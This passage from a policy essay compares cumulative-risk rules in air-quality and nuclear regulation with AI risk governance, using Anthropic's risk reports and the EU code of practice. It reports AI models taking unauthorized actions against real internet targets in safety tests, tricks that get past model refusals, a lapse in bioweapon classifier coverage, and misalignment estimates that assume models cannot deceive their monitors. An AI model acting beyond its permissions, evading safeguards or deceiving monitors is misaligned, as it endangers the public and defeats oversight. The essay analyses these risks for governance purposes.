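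The EPA dropped that condition in its 2018 guidance because it thought its new method made the level safe to use almost anywhere. Permitting authorities may still demand more analysis, but they don't have to. The older advice was better because it withheld the exemption where even a small addition could take the total over the limit. Keeping a running total of exempt additions would address the problem more directly, and it would take much less work than fully modeling each small source.

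### Offsets where the cap is exceeded

Under a strict cap, once an area exceeded the limit, regulators would have to refuse every new factory, however clean, while the old ones kept running. The Clean Air Act avoids this with offsets, which AI regulators might be able to copy. A company that wants to build a large new source must get other sources to cut their emissions by at least as much as it will add. For example, a factory that will emit 100 tons a year can open without raising total emissions if the company pays an older plant to install filters that remove 100 tons a year.

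Offsets thus require the net addition to be zero or less when the total is too high:

$$\Delta_{\text{factory}} - \Delta_{\text{cuts}} \le 0$$

If a company must cut more pollution than it adds, growth can reduce total emissions. For ozone, the Clean Air Act requires cuts of 1.1 to 1.5 tons for each new ton, with the highest ratio in the most polluted areas. At 1.5 to 1, a new factory that emits 100 tons must pay for 150 tons of cuts, so total emissions fall by 50 tons. This requirement is also more precise than California's "cumulatively considerable" test, because a company can calculate the cuts it must make.

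The cuts must be ones that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If the old plant was about to close anyway, paying it to close achieves nothing, and the new factory's 100 tons are a real increase. The cuts also have to reach the same people, since cleaner air on the far side of a valley doesn't help the new factory's neighbours. In a California ruling printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), an incinerator's developer relied on offsets and the best available technology. The court held that these didn't show the incinerator's own emissions to be insignificant, and that the environmental report still had to consider those emissions in light of the area's serious pollution.

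## Nuclear licensing: limits on total risk and on each increase

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies a combined criterion to individual reactors, much as the Clean Air Act does to areas with clean air. When a company wants to change something its licence covers, such as how often it tests a pump, the NRC considers both how much the change would add to the risk of an accident and how high the plant's risk already is. Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes this method for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, and companies may use a different method if they can justify it. The NRC first announced the guide in *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998). The current revision is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

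### From equipment failures to accident frequencies

The guide uses two measures of risk. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year of operation that severely damage the reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency includes only those accidents in which radioactive material escapes rapidly from the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, before emergency measures such as evacuation take effect. These accidents could soon sicken or kill people nearby.

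A frequency of one in 10,000 years is too low to measure by observation, so engineers calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how accidents develop. They begin with an event that could start an accident, follow what happens if each safety system works or fails, and trace each failure back to broken parts and human errors, for which they have records.

Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and one time in 1,000 a shared fault disables both. If neither starts, the crew fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten, and the fuel overheats. These accidents contribute

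$$0.05 \times (0.02^2 + 0.001) \times 0.1 = 7 \times 10^{-6}$$

to the yearly core damage frequency. More than two-thirds of this comes from the shared fault, which an engineer who treated the generators as independent would have missed. If the containment fails early in one of every 20 such accidents, they also add $3.5 \times 10^{-7}$ to the large early release frequency. The engineers repeat the calculation for other ways an accident could begin, including fires, floods and earthquakes, and add up the results.

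### The limits

The table gives the NRC's limits in accidents per million reactor-years, so an increase of 10 means one additional accident per 100,000 years at that plant, and a total of 100 means one per 10,000 years.

| Increase in core damage | Increase in large early release | The NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | Above 1 | Doesn't normally consider the change |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the company can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 100 for core damage or 10 for large early release |
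| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Considers it without a calculated total, unless there are signs that the total is well above those levels |

A change must satisfy both sets of limits, and a change that clearly reduces risk satisfies them automatically. Signs that total risk is high include a partial analysis that already puts it above the limit, or a worrying operating history. When there are such signs, the NRC wants the company to look for ways to reduce the risk instead of adding to it.

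For core damage, the largest increase $\delta$ that the NRC will normally consider depends on the plant's total $R$:

$$\delta(R) = \begin{cases} 10^{-5} & \text{if } R < 10^{-4} \\ 10^{-6} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold falls as the baseline rises, as in California's "cumulatively considerable" test, but here a company can look up how far it falls. The threshold never reaches zero, so there is no strict cap on total risk. A plant with a baseline above 100 can still apply for a very small increase, although it may have to explain why it shouldn't be reducing its risk.

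Three hypothetical changes to a plant show how the limits work. The plant has a core damage frequency of 40 and a large early release frequency of 3.

| Change | Added core damage | Added large early release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a group of valves less often | 0.4 | 0.03 | Considered without a calculated total |
| Allow longer repairs to a diesel generator while the reactor runs | 5 | 0.2 | Considered, because both totals are low enough |
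| Maintain the valves that seal the containment less often | 0 | 2 | Not normally considered |

The third change wouldn't make fuel damage more frequent, but more of the accidents would release radioactive material early. The large early release frequency would rise from 3 to 5, half the limit on the total, so a purely absolute criterion would allow the change. Conversely, the NRC wouldn't consider the second change at a plant with a core damage frequency of 150, although it would add exactly as much risk there as at the safer plant.

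The NRC treats these figures as approximate and reviews an application more closely when it is near a boundary. A company slightly over a limit can still argue, for example, that its calculation was too pessimistic. Some companies have permission to approve certain changes themselves, but they must take a change to the NRC if the calculated risk exceeds a limit even slightly.

In the guide, the NRC says it could have allowed larger increases while still adequately protecting the public. It chose stricter limits because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

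### Guards against accumulation

Limits on each change wouldn't stop a plant from becoming more dangerous in small steps. The plant in the example could make 60 changes that each add just under 1, and its core damage frequency would rise from 40 to almost 100.

The main protection is that the company has to keep the total up to date. Its risk model must represent the current plant, including earlier changes. With each application, the company must also list the effects of any changes it has submitted to the NRC that aren't in the model yet. Each new change is measured against the plant's current risk, which earlier changes may have raised, but the total includes those earlier increases, and a plant whose total passes 100 loses the larger allowance. If an application is close to the limits, the company must also describe the combined effect of past changes and the trend in the plant's risk.

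However, the NRC sets no limit on the accumulated increase. George Apostolakis, then one of the agency's five commissioners, pointed out in 2010 that the guide required companies to track cumulative increases but gave no numerical guidance on them. The same is true of the 2018 revision. A plant that starts at 40 can therefore add most of the remaining 60, whereas the Clean Air Act's increments would limit a similar rise to a fixed amount above the baseline.

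Companies may also submit several changes together. This can be reasonable, since one change may offset another, but it could also hide a large increase. If one change adds 12 units of risk and another removes 8, the net increase is only 4. The NRC therefore wants the company to assess each change separately as well as the whole bundle, and expects the changes to be related. The company also should not trade a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, for a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. This restriction is sensible because earthquake risk is harder to estimate, so the calculated reduction may not be real.

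Other requirements apply however small the calculated increase is. The plant must keep its defence in depth, the principle that several layers of protection should each be able to stop an accident or limit its harm. The NRC counts four layers: a robust design, systems that prevent core damage, the containment, and protection of the public through remote siting, shelter or evacuation. Even if a company's model showed that core damage almost never happens, the company couldn't give up the containment. It also shouldn't rely too heavily on procedures and temporary equipment to make up for weaker permanent systems. The change must also leave sufficient safety margins, meaning that the plant still meets engineering codes and the criteria in its safety analysis, or has enough room for error.

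After the change, the company has to monitor whether the equipment performs as the company assumed in its model. The NRC worries most about changes that affect many similar parts at once. If a plant starts testing all its valves every two years instead of every year, they could deteriorate together, and backup valves would fail along with the main ones. When the effects are uncertain, the NRC expects the company to phase the change in so that problems show up before the change reaches the whole plant.

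### The 1986 safety goals

The limits come from a policy statement the NRC adopted in August 1986. One of its goals is that "individuals bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant, according to a later NRC staff paper. Another is that the risk to society should be no greater than that from other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

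The NRC defined a significant addition as more than 0.1% of the risks people already face. It compares the risk of dying soon after a nuclear accident with the risk of dying in other accidents, and the risk of dying later from cancer with the risk of cancer death from other causes. It uses large early release frequency as a proxy for the risk of early death and core damage frequency as a proxy for the risk of later cancer death, because calculating deaths directly would require a much larger model that includes weather, population and evacuation.

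Suppose that accidents of all kinds kill 5 in 10,000 people a year. The nuclear plant may then add at most 0.1% of that, or $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per person per year. A plant at the limit for large early releases meets this objective if each release would kill the average person living nearby with a probability of at most 5%:

$$10^{-5} \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

If cancer kills 2 in 1,000 people a year, the same calculation shows that a plant at the core damage limit meets the cancer goal as long as each accident gives the average neighbour no more than a 2% chance of dying from cancer. How well the limits match the goals therefore depends on the accuracy of estimates of the harm from a release. Commissioner William Ostendorff argued in 2010 that early results from new research suggested the older estimates overstated the harm. If so, the limits are stricter than the goals require.

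The goals themselves are marginal criteria, because they compare the added risk with the risks of ordinary life. They also state the added risk as a percentage, which Koessler and colleagues advise against for AI. Gregory Jaczko, the NRC's chairman in 2010, noticed that if other industries become safer, 0.1% of the remaining risk is a smaller amount, so the limits on reactors might have to become stricter even if the goals stay the same.

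The goals and the limits both apply to one plant at a time. The United States had 104 power reactors in 2010. If each had been exactly at the core damage limit, there would have been about one core damage accident per century on average. With 400 reactors there would be one every 25 years, and every plant would still comply. The NRC's "total" is therefore the standalone risk of one plant and excludes the ecosystem risk from all reactors together.

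### Changes that need no approval

Companies make many smaller changes without asking the NRC, under section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations (eCFR). A company needs a licence amendment if the change would alter the plant's technical specifications, which set its operating conditions, or cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety report already covers. Similar tests apply to equipment failures and to an accident's consequences.

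In 1998 the commissioners told their staff to write a rule that allowed minimal increases, with "minimal" meaning more than negligible, according to a staff paper (NRC, 1999). This definition leaves much open to interpretation. For consequences, the staff proposed that an increase count as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated radiation dose and the regulatory limit. A further guideline value could restrict the increase to less than that.

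Suppose the limit is 25 units and the calculated dose is 5. The first change can add 2 units, which is 10% of the gap of 20. The next can add 1.8, because the gap is now 18. After $n$ such changes the dose is

$$25 - 20 \times 0.9^n$$

The dose never reaches 25, so a series of small steps can't cross the limit, as it could with a fixed allowance per change. But after seven changes the dose has tripled to more than 15, without the NRC approving any of them. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, complained in 1999 that nobody had properly justified the 10% figure. It also wanted a clearer explanation of how the agency would manage successive increases.

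### The dispute over new reactors

By 2010, companies were designing large reactors with estimated core damage frequencies at or well below 1 per million reactor-years. Some estimates were a thousand times lower than those for existing plants. NRC staff warned in *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2010) that the permitted increases could erode this improvement. For a new reactor with a core damage frequency of 0.1 per million reactor-years, a change that adds 0.9 counts as very small but makes core damage ten times as likely. After ten such changes, the frequency is 9.1, which is 91 times the original but still far below 100.

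The staff offered the commissioners three options:

1. Keep the existing guidance.
2. Work out changes to it that would prevent a significant loss of safety over a new reactor's life.
3. Set lower numerical limits for new reactors.

The staff recommended the second option, and the advisory committee agreed. Industry representatives wanted the same rules for old and new reactors. A representative of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought it was too early to choose but said the public should benefit from safer designs through stricter limits. The staff pointed out that under the third option, a company that paid for a safer reactor would have less freedom to operate it than the owner of an old one. That could discourage companies from building safer reactors.

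The NRC's *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2011) records how the five commissioners voted. Kristine Svinicki preferred the existing guidance, calling the regulation of much safer reactors "a problem worth having". Ostendorff argued that companies had applied for licences on the understanding that the limits would stay the same. In 1990, the Commission had already rejected a core damage target ten times stricter. William Magwood doubted that owners would have any reason to make their plants less safe. But he also noted that the NRC routinely lets plants use up some of their safety margin to raise their power output, which gives owners a reason to do so.

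Only Apostolakis approved the staff's recommendation outright. He warned that the low estimates left out hazards specific to each site, such as earthquakes and tornadoes, and might rise significantly once engineers included them.

In March 2011 the commissioners decided that the existing goals and Regulatory Guide 1.174 "are sufficient for new plants", and that safer reactors should have more operational flexibility. Nine days later, a tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima, Japan. The accident was a reminder of how much an outside hazard can matter, though it didn't bear directly on the American limits.

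The commissioners also told the staff to test the decision on realistic examples. In the NRC's *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors* (2012), the staff reported finding no potentially significant loss of safety from the licensing rules. This is weaker support than it seems, because the staff took the commissioners' decision on the safety goals as given when judging what was significant.

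The exercise found a gap that, in the worst case, would have let a company permanently shut down some equipment meant to limit severe accidents without asking the NRC first. It also found that one of the agency's indicators of how well safety systems perform would be largely ineffective for new designs. These reactors start from such a low risk that a serious fault may not raise the calculated frequency of accidents enough to trigger a response. NRC staff wanted to add fixed engineering criteria that would trigger one anyway, while the advisory committee preferred to judge changes relative to each plant's own risk.

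The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2012) records that the commissioners agreed to close the gap for future designs, but rejected the engineering criteria and asked for another look at relative measures. Two years later they rejected a broader plan to supplement the calculations with qualitative measures. They told the staff to develop a structured qualitative assessment only for events and conditions that the risk models didn't cover (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2014). The numerical limits for licence changes remained the same for every reactor.

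The commissioners were probably right about those limits. An increase of 0.9 per million reactor-years adds as many accidents at an old plant as at a new one, so it would be odd to forbid it only at the safer plant. The best counterargument is that a low calculated risk also protects against mistakes in the calculation. If a new reactor's true core damage frequency is 50 per million reactor-years instead of 0.1, because the model left out a geological fault beneath it, the company may add 10 more, believing the total is still far below the limit.

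There is some evidence that the limits haven't led to a steady rise in risk. Ostendorff said existing reactors had become safer under them, partly because the NRC's oversight rewarded companies for managing risk well. But he gave no figures, and better equipment and experience may explain much of the improvement.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The main obstacle to using a combined criterion for AI is that it requires a usable estimate of total risk. Nuclear engineers can produce one because they have decades of records on pumps, valves and generators and broadly agree on how a reactor accident develops. Even so, the NRC distinguishes three ways the estimate can be wrong.

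Failure rates are never known exactly, so analysts give each one a probability distribution, calculate the resulting distribution for the total and compare its mean with the limit. The mean takes account of unlikely but very high values, but it can be below the limit even when the true value may be far above it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a plant's core damage frequency is 20 per million reactor-years and a 10% chance that it is 500. The mean is 68, which is below the limit of 100, despite the 10% chance that the true frequency is five times the limit.

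Experts may also disagree about how to model something, such as how a crew behaves in an emergency or how a pump's seals hold up without cooling. A single average doesn't settle such a disagreement, so the company has to repeat the calculation with other assumptions that the technical community broadly accepts and that have at least as sound a basis. The change should generally stay in the same region of the table. If it doesn't, the company can add protective measures or monitor the plant more closely.

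The hardest problem is that the model is incomplete. Analysts can repair some omissions, either by adding what is missing, such as accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down, or by showing that it couldn't affect the decision. They can't repair others, such as the effect of a badly run organisation on a plant's risk, which the NRC acknowledges nobody can yet calculate. Defence in depth is meant to cover such omissions, because a containment can work even in an accident that nobody thought of.

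These problems are smaller for the increase than for the total, since a change usually affects only part of the model. A company can also design a change so that it doesn't affect anything the model leaves out. This supports the argument that added risk is easier to estimate, and gives the NRC a practical reason to accept very small increases without a calculated total. The problems remain for larger increases, because the company has to show that the whole plant is safe enough.

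Total risk will also be harder to estimate for reactors that work differently from large light-water reactors. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) points out that experience with those reactors may be of limited use for licensing and operating more advanced designs.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC to help companies build more reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC proposes security regulation changes*, 2026). Some of the resulting changes affect how companies decide whether they need approval.

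In June 2026 the NRC issued a guide that accepts an industry method based on risk estimates as an alternative to the usual criteria of section 50.59, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. On 1 July it proposed a rule on how companies site, license, build, modify and operate reactors, as described in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks" and that the agency's regulations had not kept pace with new technologies.

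The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* describes two changes that the proposed rule would make to section 50.59. Companies could use calculated risk to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change some methods of analysis without the review the NRC now requires, if they had an acceptable programme for checking those methods and their uncertainties.

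The first change could be an improvement, because a number is easier to check than the word "minimal", and companies could add up the numbers from successive changes. The second is riskier, because a new method can lower a plant's calculated risk without making the plant any safer. If it lowers the calculated core damage frequency from 40 to 25 per million reactor-years, the company could then add another 15 per million of real risk. The new method may well be more accurate, but the company benefits whenever the calculated risk is lower, and under the proposal the NRC might not check the method before the company uses it.

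## Combining the two criteria for AI

US nuclear and clean-air regulators set numerical criteria for both the total level of risk or pollution and each increase in it. Nobody does this for AI yet, but Anthropic's risk reports and the EU's code of practice include some parts of this approach.

### Anthropic's paired assessments

Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic reports on the risks of all its models every three to six months. The first report, *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covers known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. For each risk, Anthropic makes a "marginal" assessment of how much its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It also makes an "absolute" assessment of how high the risk would be across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

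This "absolute" risk is the total risk there would be if every developer acted like the company making the estimate, so it differs from both the standalone risk of one system and the real ecosystem risk. Suppose four careful developers each add a separate risk of 2 in a million per year, and a fifth, careless developer adds 60. A careful company would report an added risk of 2 and an "absolute" risk of 10, but the real total is 68. The hypothetical figure is still useful because a company can estimate it without knowing anything about its rivals, and can use it to identify practices that are tolerable only while few companies follow them.

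Anthropic's assessment of known chemical and biological weapons shows how the two criteria work together. The threat is an individual or small group that uses a model to obtain such a weapon. In the company's main trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio was about 2.5, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with the stronger Opus 4.6. It wasn't sure how dangerous its best models were, so its case for low risk depended mostly on classifiers, programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Since May 2025 it had found no publicly known method that reliably got past them, although it had been slower than it hoped to fix the weaknesses that hired testers found.

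Anthropic concluded that its models' marginal contribution to this risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it believed the same was true of the absolute risk, without giving a separate argument. It took the same approach to new weapons and automated research.

The same verdict can be right for both criteria. If every company had classifiers as good as Anthropic's, an attacker blocked by one company couldn't turn to another. But in the same report, Anthropic writes that widely known tricks get past the refusals of most current models. The total risk could therefore be higher than either assessment, and Anthropic doesn't rate it. Giving both assessments is informative only when they differ. When the absolute one is low, the marginal one adds little, because one company's share of a low total is normally low too.

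All of Anthropic's ratings come with the caveat that its models may help other developers build dangerous systems sooner, through distillation, leaked ideas or the investment that its success attracts. Anthropic says this effect is hard to analyse and could raise or lower risk overall.

According to Mowshowitz's (2026) detailed commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report also covers both kinds of risk. Anthropic now rated biological risk as low but not negligible, and it retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for almost a year, about 50,000 people working for a contractor had exchanged 133 million messages with its models without the biological classifiers. The gap was probably open when the February report came out. Anthropic thought it unlikely that anyone had exploited the gap and worried more about similar ones it hadn't found.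 Such gaps matter for both assessments, because an industry with practices like Anthropic's would presumably make similar mistakes.

The rating for misaligned AI systems also rose from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the change mainly to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July. In 10 of 122 runs, models acted against real targets on the internet without permission. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions.

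### Who approves a marginal argument

Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must disclose more than usual if it finds that the absolute risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. It has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

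Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the decision, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose part of its board. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have triggered the approval rule so far. It rated the absolute risks low in February and, by Mowshowitz's account, again in August, so it didn't need to argue that its share was small.

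The weakness of the rule is that Anthropic decides whether the absolute risk is high. Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and he would be inclined to call the misalignment risk medium. The word Anthropic's staff choose may therefore determine whether the board has to vote.

The evidence behind some of these judgements is thin. In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", although Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.613 on an internal research test. At 0.6, the company could no longer rule out that the model matched a junior researcher. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises a later judgement on new weapons because it may have depended on fewer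 than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons.

Anthropic has also changed one of the limits. Its threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's view that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but an absolute criterion can shift as easily as a baseline if the company that must meet it can also rewrite it. METR (2026) had access to some unpublished material when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. The Trust can demand such an outside review, but had not done so for the August report.

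### The EU's reference models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each large-scale risk from its most capable models, a developer must define measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what the model can do. It must explain how it uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go ahead only if it finds that each risk and the model's overall risk are acceptable.

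This is an absolute criterion on standalone risk, and each developer sets its own limit. At least one tier must be above the one the model has reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier must define another. This encourages planning but also lets developers keep extending the scale as their models advance.

The Code has a marginal element too. A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model gets lighter treatment, and in particular its developer can skip the independent outside evaluation. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

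- It has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or it was on the market before the Code came out.
- The developer knows enough about how it works, what it can do and what safeguards it has.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model mustn't create materially different ways of causing harm, have any known difference that would increase the risk, or score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks.

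These conditions prevent most of the predicate creep seen in medical devices. If a "full" assessment means one without the exemptions, a model released after a lighter assessment can't become a reference model itself. Each new model is then compared directly with a fully assessed one, so it can't be much riskier than that model, however many models the developer releases this way. If the lighter assessment counts as full, negligible increases in risk can add up. Twenty successive increases of 1% would make the last model 22% riskier than the first.

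Even on the stricter reading, the Code leaves two gaps. First, models from before the Code can serve as references without a full assessment, much as the FDA accepted devices from before 1976. Second, the Code doesn't limit the number of similarly safe models. Twenty compliant models pose about twenty times the risk of one if each is a separate source of accidents.

The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption is designed to change as open models improve, so a closed model can lose its required protection a few months after release just because open models have caught up. The comparison should at least cover each dangerous skill separately, because a model can be weaker than the best open one overall and still be better at biology.

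### A rule in four parts

A regulator could combine the two criteria more directly. In the engineered epidemic example, let $R$ be the current total risk, $\Delta$ the risk a release would add, and $S$ the sum of the risk that accepted releases have added since a fixed date, all in millionths per year. The numbers are only for illustration.

1. **A ceiling.** The total may not exceed 100.
2. **A limit on each addition.** A release may add at most 10, and at most a fifth of the room left below the ceiling.
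3. **A running sum.** Accepted releases may together add at most 35 after the fixed date, including additions that each look too small to matter.
4. **A rule for when the total is too high.** At or above 100, a release may go ahead only if it adds nothing, or if its developer pays for cuts elsewhere of at least 1.5 times what it adds.

Below the ceiling, a release passes if

$$\Delta \le \min\left(10,\ \frac{100-R}{5}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad S+\Delta \le 35$$

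The second part resembles the NRC's smaller allowance for riskier reactors, but it tightens gradually. An accepted release can use at most a fifth of the room left under the ceiling, so it can't push the total over unless someone has measured wrongly. Theft or a developer not bound by the rule can still push the total over the ceiling.

The fourth part adopts offsets from air-quality law. $S$ falls when a developer pays for a reduction in risk, or when a system lowers risk by replacing a worse one. Other improvements, such as a new law on DNA screening, lower $R$ but not $S$. If they lowered $S$ too, developers could add back all the risk that a public safety measure had removed.

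The table follows one sequence of releases, starting from a total of 40. The verdicts for each criterion alone are based on the same limits, 100 for the total and 10 for an addition. Each row starts from the total reached so far under the combined rule.

| Release | Total before | Net addition | Absolute alone | Marginal alone | Combined rule | Total after | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
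| Model 1 | 40 | 8 | Passes | Passes | Passes | 48 | 8 |
| Model 2, a large jump | 48 | 30 | Passes | Fails | Fails | 48 | 8 |
| Model 3 | 48 | 9 | Passes | Passes | Passes | 57 | 17 |
| Model 4 | 57 | 9 | Passes | Passes | Fails (limit 8.6) | 57 | 17 |
| Model 4 with better safeguards | 57 | 6 | Passes | Passes | Passes | 63 | 23 |
| *A screening law removes 15* | 63 | | | | | 48 | 23 |
| Model 5 | 48 | 8 | Passes | Passes | Passes | 56 | 31 |
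| Model 6 | 56 | 7 | Passes | Passes | Fails (sum would be 38) | 56 | 31 |
| *An open model from outside the rule adds 70* | 56 | | | | | 126 | 31 |
| Model 7 | 126 | 4 | Fails | Passes | Fails | 126 | 31 |
| Model 7 with cuts of 6 elsewhere | 126 | −2 | Fails | Passes | Passes | 124 | 29 |
| A safer replacement for old software | 124 | −12 | Fails | Passes | Passes | 112 | 17 |

If the regulator had used only the marginal criterion from the start, the total would have ended at 128. With only the absolute criterion, it would have ended at 166, because the regulator would have accepted the large increase while there was room under the ceiling and later refused the safer replacement because no room was left. Under the combined rule the total ends at 112, still above the ceiling. No rule for participating developers could have prevented the 70 that came from nonparticipants.

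The refusal of model 6 is the hardest to defend, because the total is only 56 and the public loses the model's benefits. The best reason for it is that the regulator has already accepted several additions based on uncertain tests, and should check what they add up to before allowing more. The running sum is most useful if reaching its limit prompts this check, after which the regulator can openly set a new date and allowance.

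### If nobody can estimate the total

Applying the ceiling requires an estimate of total risk, and the August report shows how rough such an estimate can be. Anthropic estimated the chance of a catastrophe from a new biological weapon in three steps. Mowshowitz quotes a 1% to 10% chance that a given state or group makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. With about ten such groups, these ranges multiply to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall range Mowshowitz gives. Mowshowitz thinks some of the inputs are far too low, especially the chance of accidental release.

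In the table's units, that range is 5 to 2,000 in a million per year. If the true figure is equally likely to lie anywhere in this range on a logarithmic scale, its median is 100 and its mean is about 330. A regulator who compared the mean with the ceiling of 100, as the NRC does, would find the total more than three times too high, while one who used the median would find it exactly at the ceiling.

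Estimates for misaligned AI are weaker still. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic splits most of this risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears almost everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations. For each kind $k$ it multiplies three factors:

$$R = \sum_k P_k\,H_k\,U_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, $H_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic describes the factors in words such as "low", and many of them depend on the assumption that its models can't yet deceive the people and programs monitoring them. If that assumption is wrong, all the factors that depend on it are wrong too. If three factors are each ten times too low, their product is a thousand times too low. The post calls many of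 the arguments hand-wavy, though it welcomes the attempt.

This objection rules out a precise ceiling and any limit that depends on the exact room left below it. It affects the fixed limit of 10 and the running sum less, since they require only estimates of what has changed. But errors accumulate in a sum. If tests understate each of fifteen additions by 2, the sum is 30 too low. The regulator should therefore also measure the whole increase directly, for example by comparing people who have today's best tools with people who have the open models from the starting date, which remain available. The regulator would still need to estimate how many people attempt an attack.

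The rule for an excessive total is the most workable for AI because a regulator has to decide only whether the total risk is clearly too high and whether a release would increase it. A panel of outside experts could make the first decision without agreeing on a number, although experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 400 may not agree on whether the total is too high either.

### If nobody sees every developer

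A developer can estimate how much risk it adds, but only someone with information from all the developers can keep track of the total. For example, the August report mentions "Model 2", a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic uses only internally. Outsiders couldn't have included it in any total before Anthropic disclosed it.

*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes a law that would help. It would cover companies that train models with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and have independent evaluators review it. The report would also have to cover any internal models that are substantially riskier than the company's public ones. Under one option, a government agency could fine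 a company or stop it from deploying further models if its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency would receive most of what it needs to calculate the total risk, but the proposal doesn't ask it to do so. Each trigger for action concerns a single developer, so the risk from each of ten companies could be acceptable even if their combined risk was not. Adding up the reports wouldn't give an accurate total, because two models that attackers can use interchangeably would count twice. The agency would have to test what someone can do with all the available models together. It could include open models from companies the law doesn't cover, since anyone can download and test them.

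One of the proposal's safeguards against abuse also conflicts with a running sum. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, but under the combined rule the first of two identical models may pass and the second fail because the allowance has run out. Dividing the allowance among developers in advance would be fairer. With five developers, each could add 7 of the 35, and one that wanted more could buy some of another's share.

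Without a central body, a company can still apply the limit on each addition and keep its own running sum, which prevents it from splitting a large addition into small steps. But if five companies each allow themselves 35, together they can add 175.

### If one developer can't lower the total

Anthropic's collective-action argument applies to the ceiling too. Once the total is 126, a careful company that withholds a model that would add 4 leaves the total at 126. This is a good reason for a company acting alone not to adopt the ceiling, but a weak objection to a regulator imposing one, because a regulator can restrict the other companies too.

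The fourth part requires a company to avoid raising the total risk, but not to lower it by itself. The company can still release a model that adds risk if it funds large enough reductions elsewhere. It could fund DNA screening or help hospitals update their software, provided that this reduces the same kind of harm and wouldn't have happened anyway. For an open-weight model, the reductions would also have to last, because a year of extra screening doesn't compensate for weights that stay public permanently. Offsets are less promising for loss of control, because nobody knows how to measure how much risk a safety project has removed.

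A company might claim instead that its presence at the frontier lowers total risk, as a careful third developer can in the racing example. The combined rule allows for this, since any release that reduces total risk passes the fourth part. But the company would have to show the reduction, and Anthropic writes that the effect of accelerating AI could go either way. On that evidence, the company couldn't count its influence on the industry as a reduction in risk.

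Two changes could turn Anthropic's approval rule into a voluntary version of the fourth part. First, outside reviewers rather than the company would decide whether the absolute risk is high. Second, if they found that it was, the company would have to pay for reductions in risk larger than the risk it adds, as well as win a vote of the board and the Trust, before going ahead. Neither change depends on what competitors do, though the second could be expensive for a company whose competitors don't pay for such reductions.
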